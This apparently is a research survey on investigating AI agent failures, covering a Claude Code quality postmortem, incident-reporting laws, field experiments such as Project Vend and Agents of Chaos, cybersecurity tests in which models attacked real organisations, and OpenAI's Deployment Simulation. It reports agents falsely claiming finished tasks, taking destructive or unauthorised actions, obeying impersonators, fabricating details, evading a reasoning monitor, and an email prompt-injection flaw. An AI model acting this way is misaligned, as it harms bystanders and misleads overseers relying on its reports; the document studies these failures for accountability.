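The second decline affected Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to make the agent faster | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | The agent became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools |
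| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation |

Anthropic had made the first change on purpose and told users about it. In its tests, most tasks had slightly worse results and much shorter waits, which it judged a good trade, but customers disagreed. Internal tests could not have determined whether customers would accept the change, because that depended on how much quality they would give up for speed.

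The deletion bug was an ordinary programming error. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program cleared it on every later turn. The agent kept working but lost the record of why it had taken its earlier steps. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic's own staff had used it without catching the bug. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

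Staff use was a poor substitute for customer use here because many employees had a different version of the product. Anthropic has since said that more of its employees will use the public version.

Weeks of testing before release had shown no harm from the shorter messages. After users complained, the company's engineers removed lines from the agent's instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. This controlled test revealed the 3% drop and connected it to a particular sentence, which the complaints alone had not done.

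Anthropic credits the users who sent feedback or posted "specific, reproducible examples online" with making the repairs possible. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported many users' complaints about the company on 14 April, nine days before the postmortem. By then, Anthropic had reversed the first change and fixed the bug, but hadn't yet introduced the third change. Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's responses. Anthropic replied that it had documented the causes in full.

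### What an investigator needs to know

A session log alone can mislead users about why an agent failed. In the deletion bug, the program around the model was deleting its reasoning, but a user reading the log would have seen an agent that forgot what it was doing, and might have blamed the model. Tang and colleagues' collection of session logs runs to April 2026 and includes Claude Code, so the bug may have caused some of the failures that they attributed to the agent's handling of instructions.

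In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan separate three kinds of cause, each of which requires different records.

| Kind of cause | Examples | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System factors: how the developer built the agent | Bad training data, poor standing instructions, errors in the program that connects the model to its tools | Technical documentation, lists of recent changes, logs from the connecting program |
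| Contextual factors: the conditions of a particular use | A vague request, excessive permissions, a web page with malicious instructions | The user's prompts, the material the agent read, the tools' permissions, condition and error messages |
| Cognitive errors: visible breakdowns in the agent's work | Overlooking a file, misunderstanding a request, choosing a bad plan, botching a command | The agent's written reasoning, replies and actions |

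The agent's reasoning, replies and actions, along with timestamps, also help with the other two kinds of cause. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe the agent's observable behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

They classify cognitive errors by which of four steps went wrong, and illustrate them with an agent that adds payments to a website. The agent might fail to observe that part of the payment code already exists, or fail to understand that subscribers must pay every month. It might decide to build its own form for card numbers when a safer one is available. Or it might make a sound plan but carry it out badly, for example by leaving out the code that handles errors.

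An incident usually has more than one kind of cause. In the Replit case, the agent's breach of the code freeze was a cognitive error, and the single database for development and live use was a system factor. The empty query results, if they occurred, were a contextual factor. To explain the breach, an investigator would need the reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion. Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision, but it would still be better evidence than the agent's later apology about panicking.

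To rerun an incident, an investigator also needs the same model version, the settings that control randomness, the connecting program and the tools in their original condition. In serious cases, they may need access to the model's internals too.

Without access to a developer's records, outsiders may be unable to tell why an agent failed. One example is EchoLeak, a security flaw researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues can't tell from public information whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a request from its user, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two causes need different fixes, so outsiders also can't judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

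### Who holds which records

No single party has everything on that list. When one company supplies the model and another builds the agent, the records are typically divided like this:

| Party | What it usually has | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| User | Their own requests, the visible replies, the damaged files, the permissions they granted | The standing instructions, recent changes to the agent, the original model version |
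| Business that deploys the agent | Its instructions to the agent, tool settings, logs from its own systems, customer complaints | Details of training and of changes inside the model developer's service |
| Model developer | Requests and replies for as long as it keeps them, model versions, training records, lists of changes | The customer's files, later human review, the final outcome |
| Public | News reports, published postmortems, bug reports, volunteered logs | Nearly everything else |

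The business that deploys the agent may be the best placed to notice a wrong refund, since it can see both the agent's actions and the customer's account. But if the developer caused the wrong refunds by changing the model the night before, the business might see only that its agent had started behaving differently.

When a user reports a problem to OpenAI, the report can include a conversation number that lets the company find the full log. OpenAI also uses past conversations to test new models before release. This works only if the log exists. At the time of Ezell and colleagues' paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules. Approved customers of either company could arrange for it to store nothing.

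The developer with the oversized Azure database discovered it from a bill six months later, when a 30-day limit would already have removed Anthropic's copy of the session. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, extending it when an investigation begins, and keeping logs longer from the start where agents handle money or sensitive accounts. The last measure would help only if someone recognised the risk in advance, and setting up a database may not have looked like a financial decision.

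More incident reports won't make up for missing records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) argues that collecting information about incidents doesn't in itself lead to learning, and describes one attempt to use language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. A model can suggest that an agent forgot an instruction because of a recent software change, but investigators would need the list of changes to confirm it.

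### What the law requires companies to report

Several laws now require companies to report some AI incidents to the authorities. European data protection law, which is older and isn't specific to AI, can also apply when an agent destroys or leaks personal data.

| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The model developer | A death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | Not required |
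| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The company that supplies the system; businesses using it must inform that company | The same harms | 15 days at most, 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | Not required |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents", mainly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Anonymous yearly summaries from 2027 |
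| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to California | 72 hours | Yearly reports from a new state office |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | The organisation responsible for the personal data | Loss, destruction or exposure of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Not required, but the organisation must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high |

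The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duties for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets more precise deadlines for reporting incidents for the companies that signed it, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to property. Under the code, reports should also include the chain of events and a root cause analysis, similar to what Ezell and colleagues recommend.

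"High-risk systems" are those used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Most of the rules for these systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for many uses.

California's law has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model, and loss of control over one, which count only if they cause death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially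 more likely. Developers report these incidents, and members of the public can too, but the public can't get the developers' reports through a public records request.

#### Would the Replit deletion have qualified?

Even if California's law had already passed, it would almost certainly not have required Replit to report its agent's failure. Replit built the agent on other companies' models, so it wasn't a frontier developer under the law. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far less than $1 billion.

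In Europe, a general tool for building software isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The developer of the underlying model might have had a duty to report serious harm to property, but the deletion happened about two weeks before that duty took effect. Even under today's rules, the harm would be hard to call serious because Lemkin recovered the data within days.

Data protection law comes closer, because it covers accidental deletion and the database held records of real people. If European law had applied, the first duty to report would have fallen on Lemkin's company, which was responsible for the data, not on the agent's maker. The company could probably have argued that losing business records for a short time put nobody at risk. Any report would have gone to a data protection authority, which might have learned that records were missing but not why the agent had ignored a freeze.

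The PocketOS deletion in April 2026 is a harder case. The duties for general-purpose models were in force, and car rental companies spent more than a day without their bookings, but the host recovered that data too. The public has no way to know whether Anthropic filed a report in Europe about its model's part in the incident.

These thresholds are reasonable for a regulator that wants to know about disasters, but they exclude most of the problems found in bug reports and session logs. An agent could falsely tell a million users that it had finished their work, and the AI laws would not require anyone to report a single case unless it led to serious harm. Aviation authorities also collect reports of near misses, which reveal dangerous patterns before they cause deaths.

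### Why companies disclose failures, and why they don't

A developer that publishes a failure gives material to critics, competitors and people who might sue. Ezell and colleagues add that the law on liability for incident data is unclear, which discourages companies from recording everything and even more from sharing it. Protecting users' privacy is a real reason to withhold logs, but companies can also use it as an excuse, and outsiders can't easily tell when they are doing so.

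Customers can pressure a company to explain a failure. Anthropic faced cancellations and weeks of public complaints before it published its April 2026 postmortem. Fortune links the company's commercial success to the loyalty of software developers, and reports that the decline and the slow response were testing that loyalty. A company has much less reason to explain a failure that customers haven't noticed, so published postmortems probably overrepresent visible failures, as news reports do.

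One developer's disclosure can also prompt a competitor to check its own records. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic then searched its own records. It checked 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six, from three incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic urges other laboratories to do similar reviews.

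That is about one run in 23,500. The incidents happened in planned tests with transcripts and a known number of runs, so Anthropic had records that mass use rarely provides. It still didn't identify the break-ins until another company's announcement prompted it to search. The break-ins also appear to fall outside California's definition of a critical safety incident, since the public accounts mention no injury or catastrophic risk. If so, the state's law wouldn't have led to their disclosure.

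Employees may know about failures that their company hasn't published. California's law protects some employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to private evaluators such as METR. An employee who wants to tell an evaluator about a less severe failure, such as agents that routinely misreport their work, has to rely on the company's permission or other legal protections.

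## Field experiments designed by researchers

Researchers who run an agent themselves don't need a developer's permission to read its log. They know its instructions and tools, and they can check its claims against the actual files, mailbox or sales figures. Anthropic and Andon Labs used this advantage in Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited twenty AI researchers to try to break six agents. The phone app experiment by Kapoor and colleagues was the first in a planned series called CRUX.

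| | Project Vend | Agents of Chaos | CRUX app experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Shops in Anthropic's offices, later also a newsroom | Private chat servers and real email accounts | Apple's App Store |
| Duration | Many months in 2025 | Two weeks in February 2026 | Ten days |
| Agents | One, later three | Six | One |
| People who dealt with them | Anthropic and Andon Labs staff, later reporters | Twenty AI researchers | The research team and Apple's reviewers |
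| Records | Chat messages, the agent's notes, sales figures | Chat and session logs, with links for readers | Every action, screenshot and piece of written reasoning, all published |
| How failures came to light | Staff noticed them | Researchers provoked them and checked the results | The team read the log |

### A shop in an office

The shop began as a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Anthropic's Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without telling the agent, also played the wholesaler. The agent's email tool couldn't send real emails.

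The shop lost money. According to Anthropic, the agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Customers also talked it into handing out discount codes. After an employee questioned the point of an employee discount in a shop where nearly every customer was an employee, the agent announced that it would abolish the codes, but it offered them again within days.

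Customers will complain if there is no account to receive their payment, but they don't complain about discounts. Someone had to look at all the sales together to see that the agent was giving away its profit, and follow the agent for several days to see that it had abandoned its own reform.

One failure began on 31 March 2025, when the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a fictitious meeting with that team, where it learned that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. After that it went back to normal.

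Anthropic had the messages and the notes but couldn't say what triggered this. It mentions that parts of the setup were deceptive, such as telling the agent it was communicating by email when it was using Slack. Finding out whether the deception mattered would have required rerunning the agent from the same point with accurate information.

#### The second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers, use a web browser and collect payment before ordering. A second agent acted as its chief executive, and a third designed merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London and had far fewer loss-making weeks.

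It is hard to tell which change was responsible. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a rule that the agent had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It is less sure that the chief executive agent helped. After that agent arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. Anthropic also writes that its staff had grown tired of pressing the shop for deals, so discounts might have fallen anyway. Switching the chief executive agent on and off in alternate weeks, with everything else unchanged, would have helped to separate its effect from that of staff fatigue.

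Anthropic calls the project a "free-form experiment" and says it kept changing the setup. That was a sensible way to find out whether an agent could run a shop at all, but the constant changes make it uncertain what caused the improvement.

The better-equipped agents still made mistakes that a sales chart would not have shown. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. The shopkeeper and the chief executive sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence".

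Staff provoked several of these failures for fun, but after many months fewer of them tried. Anthropic then handed the shop to reporters at The Wall Street Journal, who found new ways to get things for free. A fixed group of testers runs out of ideas or interest, which is less of a problem with millions of customers.

### Twenty researchers try to break six agents

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to chat, email, stored notes and a computer's command line. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who controlled it and its own virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software. Most people who tested an agent didn't own it, so it should have refused many of their requests.

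The paper presents eleven case studies and some attacks that failed. In one case, a researcher gave an agent a made-up password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the email that mentioned it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After she twice approved what it called the "nuclear" option, it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The agent's owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

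Several other agents reported tasks as complete when they weren't. Researchers can catch this because they control the system and can inspect it directly. A customer who trusted the agent's report would have lost the email program and kept the secret email without knowing it.

Planting evidence makes failures easier to recognise because researchers know which details to look for. The researchers put an invented owner's social security number, bank details and medical information into ordinary emails. The agent refused to give the social security number to someone other than the owner, but when the same person asked for the whole email, the agent sent it with the number included. In another test, an agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that person.

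One pair of attacks also suggests why an agent failed. A researcher changed their display name on the chat service to match the owner's. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account's identification number hadn't changed and refused to obey. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name, and the agent accepted them as its owner, deleted its stored notes and handed over control. Shapira and colleagues explain that the agent couldn't see the earlier conversation from the new channel. The contrast between the two attempts supports this explanation, although the researchers didn't hold every other detail constant.

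The team also corrected a mistake of its own. Two agents seemed to be stuck answering each other forever, and their alarmed owner shut one down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then staged such an exchange by telling two agents to reply to each other, and it lasted about an hour before the agents stopped it. In a related attempt, an agent that had agreed to watch a file started two background programs with no stopping point and announced that the setup was complete.

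A fair objection is that the researchers made the agents unusually easy to attack. They ignored OpenClaw's security advice to keep untrusted people away from an agent's chat channels, and they let the agents run any command. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that agents open to the public will inevitably meet people who try to manipulate them. They also say their aim was "not to statistically estimate failure rates", because a single counterexample is enough to show that a weakness exists. The experiment does show that such attacks can work, but it doesn't show how much danger remains for an owner who follows the advice.

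### An app that passed review

In the CRUX experiment, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether an agent could handle the bureaucratic side of publishing software, such as certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's forms. They did not try to trick it. The agent used OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 and had its own computer and accounts. The researchers used two trial runs to fix problems in the setup, stopping both before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers.

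The agent took about 45 minutes to build a simple breathing-exercise app, complete the forms and submit it. Apple approved the app ten days later. Humans had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a crash of the OpenClaw program. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details the team had already provided.

The agent asked for help with the login details, but it made up a phone number for Apple's form without asking, using a range reserved for fiction. The team checked on the agent every day but didn't notice the made-up number until they reviewed the log. If an ordinary developer's agent had done the same, there would probably have been no complaint in the session log, no bug report and no incident for a journalist to write about.

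The researchers had told the agent that they were evaluating it and that avoidable requests for human help would count against it. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that this could have led it to make up a number instead of asking. A second set of runs without the instruction could test this, and it wouldn't have to be expensive. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and checking Apple's website for a decision cost about $975, so forty runs that stopped once the forms were complete would cost about as much as this one did.

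The log also records that, during the wait, the agent cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3 without being asked. It did this by handing the status checks to smaller helper agents and shortening its notes. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

Apple's approval is weak evidence of quality. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has obvious formatting errors.

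### When tests reach real people

A live setting usually includes people who never agreed to take part. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them, because others could use the same method to flood the App Store. They also mention AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue shared goals on the internet. Its agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

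More serious cases came from cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, ran 122 tests in which agents based on several models were asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model offered malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The attempts failed and caused no known real-world harm, according to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes.

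Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5. If the two organisations counted the same way, the other 79 runs included only one.

Anthropic's own tests had also affected outsiders. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents, one more than it had disclosed in July. The agents in these tests were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed. It then used login details leaked by one of those machines to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target with a similar name, downloaded the company's user data and deleted records.

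Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes how a similar confusion arose. Irregular, which builds cybersecurity tests, normally checks that an invented company name isn't already in use, but it overlooked a little-known web domain with the same name as a fictional target. In a handful of runs, agents tried to break into the real domain.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had given the models internet access deliberately, whereas the connection in Anthropic's own tests was accidental. Both organisations had also switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, to see what the models could do. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything, and says that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied closely.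 This is a reasonable argument against applying the failure rates to customers, but an agent still deleted a company's records.

Such events continued after the publicity. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three incidents in October 2026, when agents from another company's safety test probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff. The agents accessed no private data.

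Cutting a test off from the internet protects bystanders, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented its four incidents. But a simulated setting can be less convincing, and a model may behave differently if it detects the simulation.

### Rerunning the incident with different facts

In the log of AISI's worst run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", so it may have attacked them because it took them for characters in the exercise. If that was the only reason, clear information that they were real should have stopped it.

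Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On a long task, an agent's earlier history periodically gets too long for the model, and a summary replaces it. The researchers took the summary written just before the model submitted its malicious code and added statements and clues that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. They left the rest of the summary unchanged. The additions took more than one sentence, and the researchers tried up to 16 such edits at once.

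The researchers then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A separate program generated fake but realistic results for the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers also asked the model direct questions in the same situation, such as whether an attack would harm a real person.

With about four edits, the model said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested this way frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

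This result makes it hard to blame the attack on missing information. Researchers couldn't have settled that question from the original log, because it contained only one version of the facts. It would also have been hard to settle from a thousand similar customer logs, because their tasks, tools and instructions would all have differed.

Anthropic had already learned that such a log can be misleading. In July it wrote that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It then reran parts of the logs with small changes, and in September it withdrew the claim, saying that it shouldn't have relied on what Claude "said it believed".

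At one point in the log of the malicious package, Mythos 5 acknowledged that the internet might be real in about 11% of runs, and in about 88% when it was given evidence that it was. The share of runs in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. But when Anthropic added a single line stating that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never continued with its original plan. In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

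AISI's edits also included explicit statements, so the two results look inconsistent. Placement may partly explain the difference, since Anthropic put its line in the most recent command result, while AISI's edits were in a summary of earlier work. A warning apparently becomes less effective within a few turns. When Anthropic tested a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since.

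#### How far the reruns can be trusted

A rerun differs from the original event because another model invents the results of commands. The agent also starts from a history in which it has already begun to misbehave, so it may just be continuing a pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues rely on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which might not reflect how it reached its decisions. They describe the behaviour as "motivated reasoning", partly because all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Neither AISI nor Anthropic could trace the behaviour to a definite cause in the model's training.

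To see whether the incident was a fluke, AISI also built 100 different simulated scenarios. Anthropic made its own imitation of the malicious package incident. Both found that Mythos 5 behaved worst, but their results for newer models were far apart:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's scenarios | Took severely harmful action in Anthropic's imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | about 80% |
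| Opus 5 | 1% | about 30% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | about 30% |

The two tests measured somewhat different actions in different settings, so a rate from either one describes that test and isn't a general property of the model.

The improvement in newer models is also difficult to interpret. In only 2% of AISI's runs did Mythos 5's output mention that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Newer Anthropic models' output mentioned this much more often, so they may have become safer or better at recognising this kind of test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% its output correctly described its command results as fabricated, so AISI can't say with confidence how it would behave on a real network.

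### Small samples, selected examples and old models

Kapoor and colleagues accept that a few runs can't measure reliability. They say such experiments can show what an agent is able to do but can't rank agents, because the same agent may perform very differently on its next attempt. Once researchers know what they are looking for, they can use simulation to get more runs. AISI's figure of 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, for instance, implies at least 300 runs.

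Readers also depend on the experimenters to choose what to report. Shapira and colleagues call their case studies representative, but readers can't tell how many dull or successful interactions they left out. In their survey of similar experiments, Kapoor and colleagues found that the experimenters were often the only people who had written about them, with little independent checking. They propose publishing the logs, as they did for the phone app. Shapira and colleagues link to raw logs beside their cases, so readers can check how much prodding came before each failure.

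Anthropic's account of its shop consists mainly of charts and selected messages. The company benefits when its models look good, although it reported plenty of embarrassing material. It disclosed more about the cybersecurity incidents, publishing the complete record of the malicious package run and agreeing to let METR investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to other records and to employees.

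Researchers can have complete records and still fail to read them properly. Anthropic's first search for incidents missed a set of test records that also had internet access. One of those contained the fourth incident, which happened in January but wasn't discovered until August. The company then scanned about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that seemed to show internet access. This search turned up no further cases as serious as the first four.

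No team of people could read that much, so the search depends on software that can also make mistakes. Anthropic tested a new automated monitor that reads models' written reasoning, and found that it would have missed the malicious package incident. Mythos 5 had written so often that its surroundings were simulated that the monitor treated this as true and detected no real harm. Kapoor and colleagues recommend watching agents while they work as well as reading logs afterwards. AISI's security staff caught their incident that way, by noticing unusual data transfers, but only on 28 July, three days after the exercise began. They contained it within about an hour.

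Users may have moved on to another model by the time researchers have read the logs and written a paper. Claude Opus 4.6, which the CRUX team and Shapira and colleagues used in early 2026, had several successors by the autumn. Shapira and colleagues say they were studying the risk created by giving an agent memory, tools and authority, not trying to criticise an unfinished product. That risk may outlast a particular model, but researchers can only find out by running new tests.

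A saved scenario makes such tests much quicker. Within two months of its incident, AISI had turned the behaviour into a simulated test and run it on GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Mythos 5 had faced no equivalent test. Anthropic's pre-release checks had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet.

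## Replaying real use and releasing to a few users first

Researchers who build a test scenario have to decide what goes into it, and a model may recognise it as a test. OpenAI has tried to avoid both problems by replaying conversations that customers had with an older model. It has also tried a limited monitored release, giving a new model to a few users under close watch before releasing it more widely. With both methods, the situations come largely from real use, but the company keeps the control and records of an experiment.

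### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI published its replay method, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sets out what the company does when a new model is about to replace an old one:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model.
2. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and removes the old model's reply, along with everything after it.
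3. The new model writes a reply instead.
4. An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on OpenAI's list.
5. Another model checks every reply for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies that contain it becomes the forecast.
6. After the release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

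Because the sample is random and its size is known, the method supplies the denominator that news stories and bug reports lack.

The replayed conversations also look real to a model. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It classified almost all samples from conventional tests as tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is therefore less likely to distort the results of a replay than the results of a scenario like the ones AISI built.

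The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases in the GPT-5 series. It tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as help with violence, and most of the rest concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers forecast the rates of these behaviours for GPT-5.4 before seeing the results, and reconstructed forecasts for the earlier models afterwards.

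### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI usually compares models by giving them difficult prompts that have caused misbehaviour before. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

These percentages come from only 13 cases, all about harmful content. The simulation got 12 right and the difficult prompts got 7. Three of the prompts' six misses were on extremist content, where neither the old model nor the new one gave any unsafe answers, so the prompts predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the prompts 7 out of 10.

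The method also forecasts the rates themselves. Across the releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically have been about 7 or 15. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much more accurate than that and others much less. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
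|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what its tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have finished a task without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI uses the term "calculator hacking" for when a model uses the web browser to do a sum but behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast was about 21 times too low, and it showed a fall when the rate more than tripled.

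To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay setup. The setup caused most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect that the program they used to generate replies differed from the one that serves customers, and they say they have since fixed this. Without the setup errors, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

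#### The assumption that nothing changes

The researchers also tested a much simpler forecast: that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Deployment Simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but it did not beat the simpler forecast overall because of a few large errors.

The simulation did better than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Many rates barely moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes an assumption of no change hard to improve on. A company deciding whether to release a model can't know in advance which rates will move, so it can't pick the better method for each category. But assuming no change gives no warning of problems such as the tripling in false statements about tools, which the simulation predicted almost exactly.

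The figures above come from forecasts that OpenAI registered on 20 April 2026, after GPT-5.4's release but before the researchers had looked at the results. OpenAI had registered an earlier set on 6 March, before the release, and then improved the replay setup. The March forecasts didn't clearly beat either the difficult prompts or the assumption of no change.

#### New and rare misbehaviour

Finding a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has listed is harder than forecasting a known one. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers know of no other significant new misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. When they later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, the automated search found calculator hacking. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about.

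A search of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new types of failure. The researchers conclude that any new type occurred in at most about 3 in 100,000 replies. This assumes that their search would catch any type that appeared at least ten times, which nobody has shown.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. To find such failures, the company still relies on people who try to provoke them.

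### Why agents are harder to replay

The main study contains little of the work that agents do. It excluded Codex, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and conversations with attached files, and it covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It found that GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 259 of 100,000 replies, but that rate is for chats, not for agents that edit a company's files or handle its refunds.

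Replaying an agent's session is difficult because its tools depend on things outside the conversation. Suppose the old agent opened a file and read a web page. The new agent may open a different file, whose contents aren't in the session record. The project and the web page may also have changed since. Reconstructing everything is often impossible, and connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the harm that the replay is supposed to predict.

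OpenAI's solution is to have another model write the results of the tool calls. The company tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by its own employees. The simulating model had the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of earlier tool results. It also had read-only access to network services. When a command needed only the code, the model could run it on the copy and return the real result.

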